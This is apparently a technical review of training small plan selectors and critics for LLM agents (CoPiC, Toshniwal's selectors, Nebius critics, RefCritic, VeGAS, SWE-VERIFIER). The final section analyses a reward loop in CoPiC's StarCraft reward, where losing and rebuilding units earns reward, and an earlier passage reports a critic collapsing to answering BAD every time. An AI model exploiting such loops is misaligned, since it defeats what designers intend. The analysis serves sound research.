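TWOSOME compares a model before and after this kind of training, a comparison missing for CoPiC. The trained versions did better than the untrained model on all four tasks, two in a simulated kitchen and two in a simulated home. The untrained model never finished the harder kitchen task. The model was LLaMA-7B, over six times the size of TinyLlama, and it chose among fixed actions instead of newly written plans.

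#### A small amount of practice

CoPiC's selector seems to receive much less training than TWOSOME's. With GPT-3.5 writing the programs for ALFWorld, Tian and colleagues report that TinyLlama processed 0.55 million tokens across all six task types, including training and testing. A prompt with a task, an observation and three plans almost certainly takes at least 100 tokens, so 0.55 million tokens would cover at most 5,500 choices, or about 43 updates of 128 choices each, and testing used some of these choices. TWOSOME needed about 10,000 samples to learn the easier kitchen task and 80,000 for the harder one.

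Choosing among three sensible plans is easier than choosing among every valid action, so a few dozen updates may be enough. However, PPO may not be the best method for so little data. In *Trinity*, Xu et al. (2026) trained a small coordinator for several language models with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the weights and moves toward those that score well. They report substantial advantages over reinforcement learning and imitation learning when there are many weights to train and the budget is strictly limited. CoPiC's selector fits these conditions fairly well, although Trinity's coordinator performs a different task.

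### Rewriting the programs

The language model improves the programs by reading a record of what happened, without any gradient. Tian and colleagues give an example from the task of cooling an egg and putting it in the microwave. The agent walked to countertop 1, saw an egg there, and then tried to walk to countertop 1 again. The simulator's output showed that nothing happened. The program could go to places and open them, but the part that searched for the egg had no command for taking it. The language model used the record to identify the missing command, then changed the program to check for the object at each location and take it. In the new record, the agent picks up the egg.

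This sort of repair is beyond the selector, which can make up for a fault only when another program doesn't have it.

However, the record contains only the plans that the agent carried out, what it observed, and whether the episode succeeded. It omits the two rejected plans at each turn and which program produced each chosen plan. As the selector learns to avoid one program's bad plans, the record therefore stops showing that program's faults to the language model that could fix them. The prompts for NetHack and StarCraft also describe the selector as an oracle that picks the best plan, from the first rewrite to the last. This encourages the language model to attribute every failure to the programs, when the selector may have passed over a good plan.

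Five episodes can also be too few to reveal a fault. At a success rate of 75.6%, the last five episodes are all successes about 25% of the time, if episodes succeed independently. At 91.4%, this happens 64% of the time, and the language model's input then contains no failures. Longer summaries would make this less likely but would use more tokens. Choosing the five episodes to include failures would need no extra tokens.

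Variety among the programs depends partly on the prompt. The StarCraft rewriting prompt lists three goals in order of importance: correct building requirements, speed, and logical differences from the earlier programs. The ALFWorld and NetHack prompts specify only a better program. If the same model writes three programs from the same record, they could easily become alike, which would leave the selector little to choose from.

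### When the candidates change

Each rewrite changes the selector's options. The selector scores the words of a plan, so what it learns about a command, such as opening a drawer, carries over to any new program that uses that command.

PPO's probability ratio is meaningful only if the old and new selectors choose among the same three plans. The stored record (I, o, p, r, o′) includes the chosen plan but not the other two, so an implementation has to store those too or rerun the programs on the old observation. Rerunning may not reproduce the original plans if the programs have since been rewritten. One batch can contain choices from before and after a rewrite, because the system empties its store after each selector update, not when the programs change.

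The value estimates also go out of date, because they depend on the plans that the programs will propose later. For example, the true value of standing at the countertop might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 when a rewrite adds the command for taking the egg. Until the value estimator is updated, plans can look better than they are relative to the alternatives. An error of the same size for all three plans cancels out over many draws, but with only a few draws it raises the probability of whichever plan the selector happened to pick.

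Tian and colleagues tested a trained selector with entirely new programs. They froze the selector, discarded the old programs and had the language model write and improve new ones for three ALFWorld task types: cleaning, heating and cooling an object before placing it. The average success rate rose from 75.60% with the first new programs to 91.44% at the second iteration and 100% at the fourth. The selector therefore didn't need retraining for the new programs. The 24-point improvement came entirely from better programs, since nothing else changed. The experiment doesn't show how much the selector contributed to the 75.60%, because it didn't include a run with the same programs and an untrained selector.

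### Results in three environments

Tian and colleagues tested CoPiC in ALFWorld, in NetHack and on a production task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The NetHack tasks were to drink from a sink or fountain, to open a box or chest, and to reach experience level 3 by killing monsters. In StarCraft II, the agent had to produce a given list of units, such as 16 workers and 10 combat and support units of three kinds. The list includes two kinds of unit in the easy version, four in the medium and five in the hard.

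The experiments compared CoPiC with four methods that query a language model during the task. AdaPlanner writes a program for each task and revises it in response to feedback. Reflexion retries a task after writing a reflection on what went wrong. Prospector scores plans with a language model or with a model trained on expert data. REPL-Plan has a language model write reusable functions in an interactive programming session. The language model was GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld and StarCraft and GPT-4o in NetHack.

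The table uses results from the first version of the paper. Success rates and steps are averages over the task types in each environment, and token counts are totals in millions.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld tokens | ALFWorld steps | NetHack success | NetHack tokens | StarCraft success | StarCraft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPiC | 99.0% | 1.02 | 17.0 | 71.2% | 1.10 | 100% | 0.30 |
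| AdaPlanner | 78.1% | 7.36 | 21.8 | 60.1% | 3.10 | 78.3% | 1.30 |
| Reflexion | 72.6% | 11.13 | 33.5 | 59.4% | 5.10 | 62.7% | 2.65 |
| Prospector | 74.6% | 9.03 | 23.1 | 56.1% | 4.77 | 79.7% | 2.54 |
| REPL-Plan | 89.2% | 3.33 | 22.2 | 54.3% | 3.05 | 72.3% | 1.50 |

In ALFWorld, CoPiC failed one of 134 test tasks. That task was one of the 17 that involve placing two objects, the only type on which REPL-Plan did better, with no failures. In StarCraft, CoPiC's lead grew with the number of unit kinds. All five methods always succeeded on the easy version, but on the hard version CoPiC succeeded 100% of the time and the others between 24% and 71%. An agent trained by PPO without a language model solved neither the easy nor the medium version. NetHack was harder for every method, and CoPiC failed more than a quarter of the time.

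CoPiC uses fewer tokens because it queries a large model only to write and rewrite programs, whereas a baseline queries one repeatedly within every task. Of CoPiC's 1.02 million tokens in ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 accounted for 0.45 million and TinyLlama for 0.57 million. TinyLlama has only 1.1 billion parameters, so its tokens cost far less to process, and the saving in money is probably larger than the saving in tokens. The saving in money also grows as the agent tackles more new tasks, because the cost of writing the programs is fixed.

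#### Why the average gain changed

CoPiC's average gain in success rate is 20.29 points in the first version of the paper and 19.14 points in the conference version. Both figures are gains over the mean of the four baselines in each environment, averaged over the three environments. In the first version, the gains were 20.40 points in ALFWorld, 13.72 in NetHack and 26.75 in StarCraft.

The conference version reports a gain of 16.96 points in ALFWorld, and replacing 20.40 with this figure gives 19.14. CoPiC did slightly better than before, but two baselines improved much more. AdaPlanner's success rate on tasks that require examining an object under a lamp rose from 22% to 64%, and Reflexion's on simple pick-and-place tasks rose from 67% to 92%. The newer results are averages over five random seeds. Only 18 test tasks are of the lamp type, so one unlucky run could have produced the earlier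 22%. The average token saving was 79.39% in both versions.

Averaging over the baselines somewhat overstates CoPiC's advantage, since an engineer would pick the best available alternative. The best baseline in the table is REPL-Plan in ALFWorld, AdaPlanner in NetHack and Prospector in StarCraft. CoPiC beats these by 9.8, 11.1 and 20.3 points, or about 14 on average.

#### Was the comparison fair?

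CoPiC was trained on 120 ALFWorld training tasks, 20 of each type, and then tested on the 134 test tasks without further learning. Its main competitors, Reflexion and AdaPlanner, learned on the 134 test tasks themselves. Tian and colleagues argue that the two sets of tasks are similar in size and that testing on tasks outside the training set is more appropriate.

This difference puts CoPiC at a disadvantage in one way, because the baselines could use feedback from the test tasks. But a method that repairs its plan separately for each task can't benefit from 120 practice tasks, and equal numbers of tasks don't imply equal numbers of attempts. For the conference version, Tian and colleagues therefore ran CoPiC under the same conditions as the baselines, letting it learn on the test tasks. It still led by 17.17 points and used 87.16% fewer tokens, so the choice of practice tasks is unlikely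 to explain the ALFWorld result.

The age of the language models is a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 by itself completed between 0% and 17% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on the type of task, so any surrounding system had a lot of room to improve on it. Current models are far better at planning and programming. A current model might write one program that handles nearly every case, leaving a selector almost nothing to do, or might solve the tasks directly without a program. The cost advantage would be more likely to remain, since reusing a program is still cheaper than querying a large model at every step.

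Better models still need help in some domains. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) tests reusable programs for visual planning, where a model writes one program per domain that then runs without further queries. Among existing coding agents based on the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, the best reached a mean success rate of 60.3%. Those tasks involve understanding images and are not comparable with ALFWorld, but a second or third program might avoid many of the failures.

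CoPiC also works with open models, including one with 14 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, it succeeded on 100% of tasks when either of two DeepSeek models wrote the programs, and on 99.76% when Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did. AdaPlanner succeeded on between 64% and 80% with the same three models.

All three environments are simulations that suit this method well. ALFWorld's programs call ready-made functions that find an object by its type or list everything the agent has seen, and a mistaken command usually just wastes a step. The prompts also contain expert advice, such as a note that some StarCraft units need extra technology buildings and a suggestion to remember where corpses lie in NetHack in case the agent gets hungry. In a real kitchen, someone would have to supply reliable versions of those functions, and mistakes during the 20 practice episodes between rewrites could waste a lot of food.

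### How much the selector adds

Besides the experiment with new programs, three other experiments help show what the selector contributes. The first compared it with random choice, which had success rates 20% to 60% lower on heating and cooling tasks after the same number of practice attempts. Part of this gap may come from worse programs, because random choice produces different episodes for the language model to read, and the programs may improve more slowly as a result. Better programs are still a benefit of having a selector, but the gap doesn't measure how well the selector chooses from a fixed set of plans.

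The second is the StarCraft experiment in which two or more programs always succeeded and a single program sometimes failed. With one program there is nothing to select, so its success rates of 67% and 33% show how often a new program succeeds alone. These rates match two out of three and one out of three successful runs, which suggests that there were very few runs.

On the hard version, the system also used the fewest tokens with three programs (0.04 million), compared with 0.13 million with one, 0.11 million with two and 0.08 million with four. Tian and colleagues suggest that too few programs leave out some of the necessary technology, while too many complicate the scoring. A richer set of plans may need fewer rewrites to reach the success threshold, which would explain the fall in token use from one program to three.

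The third experiment, in the conference version, replaced the trained selector with GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. The trained selector's success rate was 19.88% higher and its token use 27.14% lower. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than TinyLlama, so this is the best evidence that experience of the environment can matter more than general ability when choosing a plan. But the judge had no such experience, so a fairer comparison would add a summary of past successes and failures to its prompt, like the one the language model receives when it rewrites the programs.

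None of the three experiments includes the untrained TinyLlama, so they cannot separate the effect of PPO from what the model could already do.

### The pet in NetHack

Tian and colleagues present one case as evidence that the selector learns long-term strategy. A NetHack character starts with a pet that fights alongside it. A living pet helps to defeat monsters later, although killing it might look like a quick way to gain experience. Tian and colleagues write that CoPiC identified keeping the pet alive as the better strategy for reaching level 3.

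The prompt already includes a rule against attacking any monster whose name contains the word "tame", along with an explanation that these monsters are pets and the condition to use in the code. The prompt for rewriting the programs repeats all of this. All three published programs contain the condition, so none of them proposes attacking a pet. A selector that chooses only among their plans cannot attack the pet, whether or not it has learned anything about long-term reward.

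According to the conference version, the baselines sometimes attacked pets even though their prompts warned against it. If so, CoPiC's advantage with pets comes from writing the rule as code, not from the selector. A program applies the rule every time it runs, while a language model that decides again at each step may overlook it.

The same three programs do give the selector a real long-term choice, about food. When the character is hungry and no monster is near, program 3 makes the character eat if it has food, while programs 1 and 2 make it explore. Program 1 has no rule for eating, and program 2 looks for food only once the character has become weak. Eating takes time and brings no immediate reward, but starving ends the game. Comparing how often a trained and an untrained selector pick program 3's plan in that situation would directly test the claim about long-term reward.

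## Training a selector on candidates whose outcomes are known

Training CoPiC's selector requires acting in a simulator to find out whether a plan was good. For many tasks, a designer can avoid running an environment during training by generating several candidates for each training problem, checking each one once and storing the results. When the selector picks a candidate, the training program looks up the stored result and gives a reward of 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 otherwise.

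Building the sets of candidates can still take a lot of computation. *TRACE* (2026) describes a selector for search agents, which answer questions by looking things up over many steps. Its training data for web questions contains 16 attempts at each of 101,323 questions, or about 1.6 million attempts. For longer searches, it reuses an existing collection covering 2,655 questions. Once a collection exists, though, a selector can be trained on it many times.

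### A one-step choice

When the candidates are finished answers, nothing happens after the choice. The return is just the reward rᵢ of the chosen candidate, and the discount plays no part. The selector's expected reward on a set for problem x is

$$J = \sum_i C(p_i \mid x, \{p_1, \dots, p_n\})\, r_i$$

The designer knows every rᵢ, so training can also learn from candidates that the selector did not pick. For a selector that turns scores z into probabilities with a softmax, as CoPiC's does, the derivative is

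$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = C(p_i)\,(r_i - J)$$

In an invented example, a selector draws plans A, B and C with probabilities of 33.8%, 45.7% and 20.5%, and only A is right. The derivatives with respect to the plans' scores are +0.224 for A, −0.154 for B and −0.069 for C, so training raises A's score even if the selector would have drawn B. In CoPiC's loop, drawing B would show only that B had failed.

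A selector like this hardly needs reinforcement learning, since ordinary gradient descent can maximize J directly. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the selector writes out its reasoning before naming a candidate. Its probability of choosing A is then a sum over every text it might write, which has too many terms to compute, and the stored results don't show which reasoning is good. Reinforcement learning instead samples some texts and makes the ones that end in a right choice more likely.

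The main drawback is that each label describes only the candidate itself. Suppose a designer labels each of the three plans from the vase example by whether it finishes the task. If the agent's hands are empty, all three plans get 0. The selector learns nothing from this set, although opening the drawer is clearly the best choice.

A designer could instead label a plan by whether the whole episode succeeded, but success also depends on which agent makes the later choices. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a value estimator for coding agents on 80,000 recorded attempts at software issues, each with a final reward of 1 or 0. The attempts came from several versions of the agent, so the estimator's prompt identifies the version whose success it should predict.

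Stored attempts can also teach long-term value. Zainullina and colleagues got the best results from training targets that mix the final outcome with the estimator's own predictions for later steps. In a separate test using only final outcomes, success rose as the discount factor approached 1. With this longer horizon, the agent was less likely to skip steps that bring no immediate reward, such as reproducing the bug or running tests. Stored attempts do not include the new situations that a newly trained selector's choices lead to, but CoPiC collects that experience as it trains.

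### A small selector for mathematics and code

Toshniwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as a selector on stored sets of candidates that the same model had written. For mathematics, they took 37,000 problems that it solved less than half the time and labeled its solutions with an automatic checker. Each set has 2 to 16 solutions, and at least one but no more than half of them are correct. They drew up to four different sets per problem. The programming sets follow the same rules, with unit tests as the checker.

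These limits suit the training algorithm, DAPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value estimator. For each mathematics set, the selector writes 16 separate responses, each ending in a choice. The advantage of response k compares its reward with the average of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 responses pick a right solution, each of those has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and provide nothing to learn from, so DAPO leaves the group out. This would always happen with a set of only right or only wrong solutions. The cap on right solutions also limits the average reward for guessing to at most 0.5.

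Each update uses 2,048 rewards (16 responses for each of 128 sets), none of which requires a new solution or check.

The table shows results for choosing among eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B. LiveCodeBench is the set of programming problems, and the trained selector in that column learned from code.

| Method | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Most common answer | 52.6% | not applicable |
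| 1.7B selector before training | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B selector after training | 54.2% | 36.8% |
| 8B selector, no selection training | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Perfect choice | 60.0% | 45.6% |

On AIME 2025, the trained selector closes 74% of the accuracy gap between a single answer and a perfect choice, compared with 2% for the same model before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so the trained selector's lead over picking the most common answer is half a problem. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the untrained model has such a strong tendency to solve problems that it performs poorly when instructed to choose. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to do the task at all, which would be consistent with the rapid rise in accuracy on mathematics.

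On code, the trained selector recovers only 28% of the gap. One explanation is that unit tests give noisier labels, since a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. These false passes matter most on hard problems. If the model writes a correct program 5% of the time and 5% of wrong programs also pass the tests, nearly half of the programs labeled correct are wrong.

The other explanation is that judging a program requires a broader understanding of it, including its algorithm, its speed and how it handles unusual inputs. The table gives this explanation some support, because the 8-billion-parameter model recovers 64% of the gap on code without any of this training. A small model's limited ability to read programs is therefore probably part of the problem. The trained selectors also improved choices among solutions from stronger generators, and training on mathematics helped with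 code.

### Rewarding verdicts instead of choices

A model can also learn from known outcomes to judge one candidate at a time. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025), from the cloud computing company Nebius, describes such an experiment. The critic reads a finished attempt at a software issue, reasons about it and ends with GOOD or BAD. The starting model, with 32 billion parameters, approved many failed attempts even when prompted to be very strict. This harms selection because a single failed attempt with a high score can be chosen over the correct one.

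Nebius first gave a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and the critic soon answered BAD every time, regardless of its own reasoning. Most of the training attempts were failures, so this strategy earned a fairly high average reward (0.8 if 80% of attempts fail, for example). Using equal numbers of successes and failures prevented the collapse but left the critic about as optimistic as before. The next two versions therefore penalized the critic for approving failed attempts.

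| Version | Success called GOOD | Failure called BAD | Failure called GOOD | Success called BAD | GOOD pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

The last column follows from the rewards. If an attempt has probability p of being right, GOOD has the higher expected reward in the "more precision" version when 0.5p − (1 − p) > 1 − p, or p > 0.8.

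Nebius then had each critic choose among ten attempts at each of 50 issues, scoring each attempt by the average of ten verdicts. One of the stricter critics chose best, and the balanced critic chose worst. Despite its optimism, the untrained critic did about as well as the other stricter critic. A very strict critic sometimes scored every attempt zero, including the correct one, while a lenient critic sometimes scored several failures highly.

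A critic rewarded for correct verdicts can therefore still be bad at choosing between candidates. It could approve every attempt at an easy issue and reject every attempt at a hard one. Most of its verdicts would be right, but they would not help it choose between two attempts at the same issue. Toshniwal's reward avoids this problem because it depends on the choice.

Some mistakes would be hard to fix with any reward. In one case, an agent changed a function but never found a second function in another file that needed the same change. The record of the attempt contained no sign of the second function, so the critic had no direct evidence of the error. More tests could reveal the error.

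#### Supervised training and reinforcement learning compared

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised training produces superficial critiques. They had a larger model critique mathematical solutions, kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on them. On AIME 2025, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its solutions using the fine-tuned model's critiques, its score rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning or gave advice too vague to use.

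They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using a reward with two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}$$

The first part of the reward is 1 for a correct verdict. The second is the share of revised solutions that are right, and it applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. Training on verdicts alone raised the score after revision to 18.5%, and further training with the second part added raised it to 21.2%. Training for the same number of extra steps on verdicts alone gave 19.6%, so the revision reward accounts for 1.6 of the 2.7 points gained.

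The revision reward takes more compute than using stored outcomes. Training samples eight critiques per solution and eight revisions per critique, so one wrong solution can require generating and checking 64 new ones. Tang and colleagues therefore kept λ at 0 for the first 600 steps, then set it to 1 for 300 steps.

How well the critic filters solutions is the more relevant test, because a selector doesn't need to write useful advice. Tang and colleagues had the critic discard the solutions it judged wrong, then took a majority vote among the rest. The table gives the results with 64 solutions per AIME problem and 16 per Olympiad problem. R1-Qwen is a 14-billion-parameter model with more training in reasoning.

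| Model and test | Vote without critic | Supervised critic | Then RL on verdicts | Then RL with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 23.4% | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5, AIME 2024 | 16.6% | 23.9% | 23.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5, Olympiad | 53.6% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| R1-Qwen, AIME 2025 | 62.0% | 62.8% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| R1-Qwen, AIME 2024 | 80.1% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
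| R1-Qwen, Olympiad | 83.3% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.7% |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts improved on the supervised critic by an average of 1.0 point, but did slightly worse in three of the six comparisons. With the revision reward, the average improvement was 2.3 points. The evidence against supervised training is therefore much stronger for writing advice than for filtering. Part of the gain may come from additional training and a larger pool of problems. The final critic takes more compute to run, because reinforcement learning lengthened the Qwen2.5 critic's output from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

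### Selectors that learn from a stronger model

Supervised training can work well when a stronger model supplies the judgments. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, trained a selector, VeGAS, for agents that do household tasks in simulators. At each step the agent proposes 16 actions, each with its reasoning. The selector writes five assessments of each action, each ending in yes or no, and the agent takes the action with the largest share of yes verdicts.

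Recorded demonstrations usually contain only successful episodes, so they include no mistakes to learn from. Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite each successful episode as a failed one and explain whether each action was right. In one rewritten episode, the agent tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. They did this for about 4,500 episodes from the LangR benchmark and 6,500 from the ALFRED benchmark, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of right and wrong actions.

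Choosing among several actions improved the agent's success rate only when the selector was trained. On LangR, the agent alone succeeded on 65% of tasks, compared with 64% with the untrained model as selector and 71% with the trained one. On ALFRED, the rates were 44%, 44% and 49%. The gain was larger on LangR tasks with more objects than the agent had handled in training, where success rose from 25% to 34%.

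Building the training data did not require running the mistaken actions. The labels are o3's judgments, so the selector may miss mistakes that o3 doesn't recognize or generate. A much cheaper teacher with 8 billion parameters still produced a selector that reached 69% on LangR, so the method doesn't depend on having the strongest available model.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) also used a stronger model as teacher, but gave it more evidence. They started with 500 successful attempts at coding tasks by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, they sampled five alternative actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates, and ran each remaining action to record its immediate result. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions with access to these results. The final dataset contains 30,000 scored actions from 6,000 steps.

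The selector, Qwen3.5-4B, learned to predict what each action would do and to score it without seeing the result. Executing one step takes much less work than finishing the task from every alternative, but it doesn't show whether the action eventually leads to success, so the teacher has to judge that.

### When to call a selector

Comparing candidates is useful only when they differ in value. Zou and colleagues express the possible gain at step t as

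$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a \in A_t} Q(h_t, a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(h_t, a)\right]$$

where h is the history so far, A is the set of sampled actions and π is the agent's policy. If three sampled actions each lead to success 70% of the time, comparing them gains nothing. If two have a 70% chance and the third only 10%, a perfect choice gains 20 points over a random one.

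The agent cannot compute this gain, so the selector first scores the single action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the selector chooses among three candidates. The table shows results for the coding agent MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 software issues of SWE-Bench Verified. Costs are relative to running the agent alone and exclude the small selector.

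| Method | Issues resolved | Cost | Steps with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 75.5% | 1.00 | none |
| Choice among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | none |
| Every step, MiniMax-M2.7 chooses | 75.3% | 3.35 | 100% |
| Every step, Qwen3.5-4B chooses | 76.4% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Some steps, untrained selector | 76.9% | 1.20 | 12.6% |
| Some steps, trained selector | 77.2% | 1.09 | 3.4% |

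The trained selector resolved about nine more issues than the agent alone, though some of this gain may be chance because results varied by about a percentage point between runs. It did hardly better than the untrained selector but requested alternatives much less often. Zou and colleagues tuned the threshold on 202 of the same issues, which could inflate the result. However, the selector also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 72.6% to 74.3% without separate tuning.

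Comparing candidates more often can make the agent worse. On those 202 issues, a simpler version of the trained selector reached 72.3% when it compared candidates at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. The agent alone reached 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the selector learned from clearly different actions, whereas one agent's proposals often differ only slightly.

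In single runs with a larger selector, the agent resolved 76.6% of issues when actions were compared only as it was finishing its work, and 75.0% when they were compared at every fifth step. Its success rate fell to 70.2% when it was told about the selector and asked for varied proposals. Asking for variety seems to have disrupted how the agent explored and repaired the code.

Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in ALFWorld. Their agent calls a critic when its own probabilities are spread over many actions or when its top two actions are nearly tied. The critic then picks one of the available actions. Suppose the agent's action is wrong with probability e, the critic corrects a wrong action with probability ρ, and a correction is worth g. Calling the critic is then worthwhile if

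$$\rho\, g\, e > c$$

where c is the cost of the call. This formula leaves out the chance that the critic replaces a right action with a wrong one. If it corrects half of the wrong actions but spoils 10% of the right ones, and both changes matter equally, even a free call does harm when e is below one in six.

With a 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and critic, the agent solved 78.3% of tasks using 56,000 tokens per task when it called the critic selectively, compared with 62.0% using 282,000 tokens when it called the critic at every step. The agent also learned from its successful episodes during the test, and its calls to the critic fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per episode. Learning alone does not explain the result, because an agent that learned in the same way without a critic solved only about a third of the tasks.

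### Every step or finished attempts

Generating several candidates at every step usually costs less than generating several complete attempts. The candidates at each step share the same history, and providers often charge less for repeated input, so the extra cost is mainly for output. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the total input cost of an attempt is four times its output cost, and repeated input is charged at a fifth of the normal price. Three complete attempts cost 3 times as much as one. If the selector is free and the attempt stays the same length, generating three candidates at every step costs 1.72 times as much as a single attempt, and doing so at only 5% of steps costs 1.04 times as much.

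Good choices can shorten an attempt, but attempts here would have to become 42% shorter to offset the extra computation of comparing candidates at every step. The largest reduction Zou and colleagues measured was 19%. Delay is less of a problem when the calls run in parallel. With its full settings, VeGAS makes 96 model calls per step in 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single call.

The two methods can also work together. On 50 software issues, Zainullina and colleagues used the same value estimator for both methods, with four candidate actions per step and five attempts per issue.

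| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Choice at every step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choice among five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

For the Qwen-based agent, choosing at every step worked as well as choosing among five attempts and should take less computation. Combining the two methods helped both agents, because better steps produce better attempts to choose from. With ten attempts, the Qwen-based agent reached 37.6% without choosing at each step and 44.1% when it did.

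Choosing among complete attempts has an advantage when a task can be done in very different ways. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, argue that a selector comparing single actions tends to keep the agent on its current plan, even if another approach would be easier. Their selector needs no training. One language model summarizes what each attempt changed on the computer, and another compares the summaries and picks an attempt. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, their GPT-5 agent succeeded 62.6% of the time with a single attempt and 69.9% when the selector chose among ten. Another GPT-5 system that chose at every step reached 63.4%, but it used a different agent, so the comparison isn't controlled.

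Irreversible actions can rule out choosing among finished attempts. Ten attempts to book a flight could result in ten bookings, whereas a step-level selector can compare ten proposed bookings before the agent makes any. Choosing among finished attempts works better for software patches, because the agent can write each patch in a separate copy of the project and discard the rest after choosing. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) adds that simulating complete episodes before acting is impossible when a task has no end or when the agent must act as events happen.

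Running attempts in parallel requires several copies of the starting environment. Software containers, which isolate a program and its files, make copying easy at the start of a task but not halfway through. Zainullina and colleagues explain that saving a running container can break its background processes, and that repeating the earlier commands may lead to a different state. These problems prevent tree search, but a selector can still choose among complete attempts or among actions the agent hasn't carried out.

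Virtual machines can give a selector observed outcomes in the middle of a task instead of predictions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes saving a machine's memory and disk, then starting several copies from that point. Each copy carries out a different action and continues for a few steps, and a judge compares the results. However, restoring a virtual machine does not undo changes outside it.

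### When reinforcement learning is worth its cost

If a selector only assigns scores and every candidate has a label, supervised training is the sensible choice because it can use all the labels directly, while reinforcement learning would add noise by sampling choices. If the selector writes out its reasoning, copying a stronger model is still a good place to start. Singhi and colleagues gained 5 to 6 points this way with only a few thousand rewritten episodes per benchmark.

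Reinforcement learning makes more sense when an automatic checker is available but a good teacher is not, or when a small selector will run often enough to justify training it. On mathematics, training made a 1.7-billion-parameter selector nearly as good as an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. On code, the larger untrained selector was still clearly better, so using it might be better than training the small one.

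Training the selector in the environment is worth the extra effort when a plan's value depends on what the agent can do afterward, as with opening the drawer. A designer who can reset the environment might estimate that value in advance by trying each candidate and continuing from the result, but the estimates would become outdated as the selector and generators changed.

None of these experiments trains the same selector on the same labeled sets with and without reinforcement learning. Toshniwal and colleagues compare their trained selector with prompting and voting. Nebius compares its reasoning critics with one that predicts a number without reasoning, so the training method isn't the only difference. Singhi and colleagues and Zou and colleagues don't include a version trained by reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues come closest, but they apply reinforcement learning to the supervised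 critic instead of using it in place of supervised training.

There is also no direct comparison between stored labels and rewards from the environment on the same multi-step tasks. CoPiC would be suitable for one. Researchers could reset ALFWorld to try all three plans from each situation, finish each episode with the same programs and selector, and train one copy of TinyLlama on the resulting labels. They could then compare it with a copy trained by PPO using the same number of simulator steps.

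## Misspecified rewards and mistaken scores

A selector can choose bad plans because the reward is misspecified or because its own scores are wrong. A misspecified reward does not capture what the designers want, so even a selector that maximises it perfectly will behave badly. When the reward is correct, the selector may still predict it poorly and give high scores to plans that receive little reward.

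Suppose designers give the agent a reward of 1 each time a vase enters the safe. The reward is misspecified because an agent gets more reward by repeatedly taking the vase out and putting it back than by putting it in once. Now suppose they give a reward of 1 only if the vase is in the safe when the episode ends, but the selector keeps choosing to search shelf 1 because vases often stand on shelves. In this case, the selector's score for searching shelf 1 is mistaken, although the reward is correct.

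Training records usually show which fault is present. If the reward is misspecified, the agent receives high rewards while the tasks go badly, whereas mistaken scores appear as high-scoring plans that receive low rewards. Further training tends to correct mistaken scores, but it makes the agent better at exploiting a misspecified reward.

### A loop in the StarCraft reward

Tian and colleagues publish the code that computes the reward in their StarCraft II task. For each kind of unit on the agent's list, let T be the target, k the number before a plan and k′ the number after it. The code pays

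$$r = \begin{cases} k' - k & \text{if } k < T \text{ and } k' \le T \\ (T - k) - (k' - T) & \text{if } k < T < k' \\ -(k' - k) & \text{if } k \ge T \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a reward of +1 for each needed unit and −1 for each surplus unit. The last line is meant for surplus units, but it also applies when the agent has enough units and loses some. With a target of 4, falling from 4 units to 3 gives a reward of −(3 − 4) = +1, and building the replacement gives another +1. The agent is then back at 4 units with a total reward of 2, and it can repeat the cycle.

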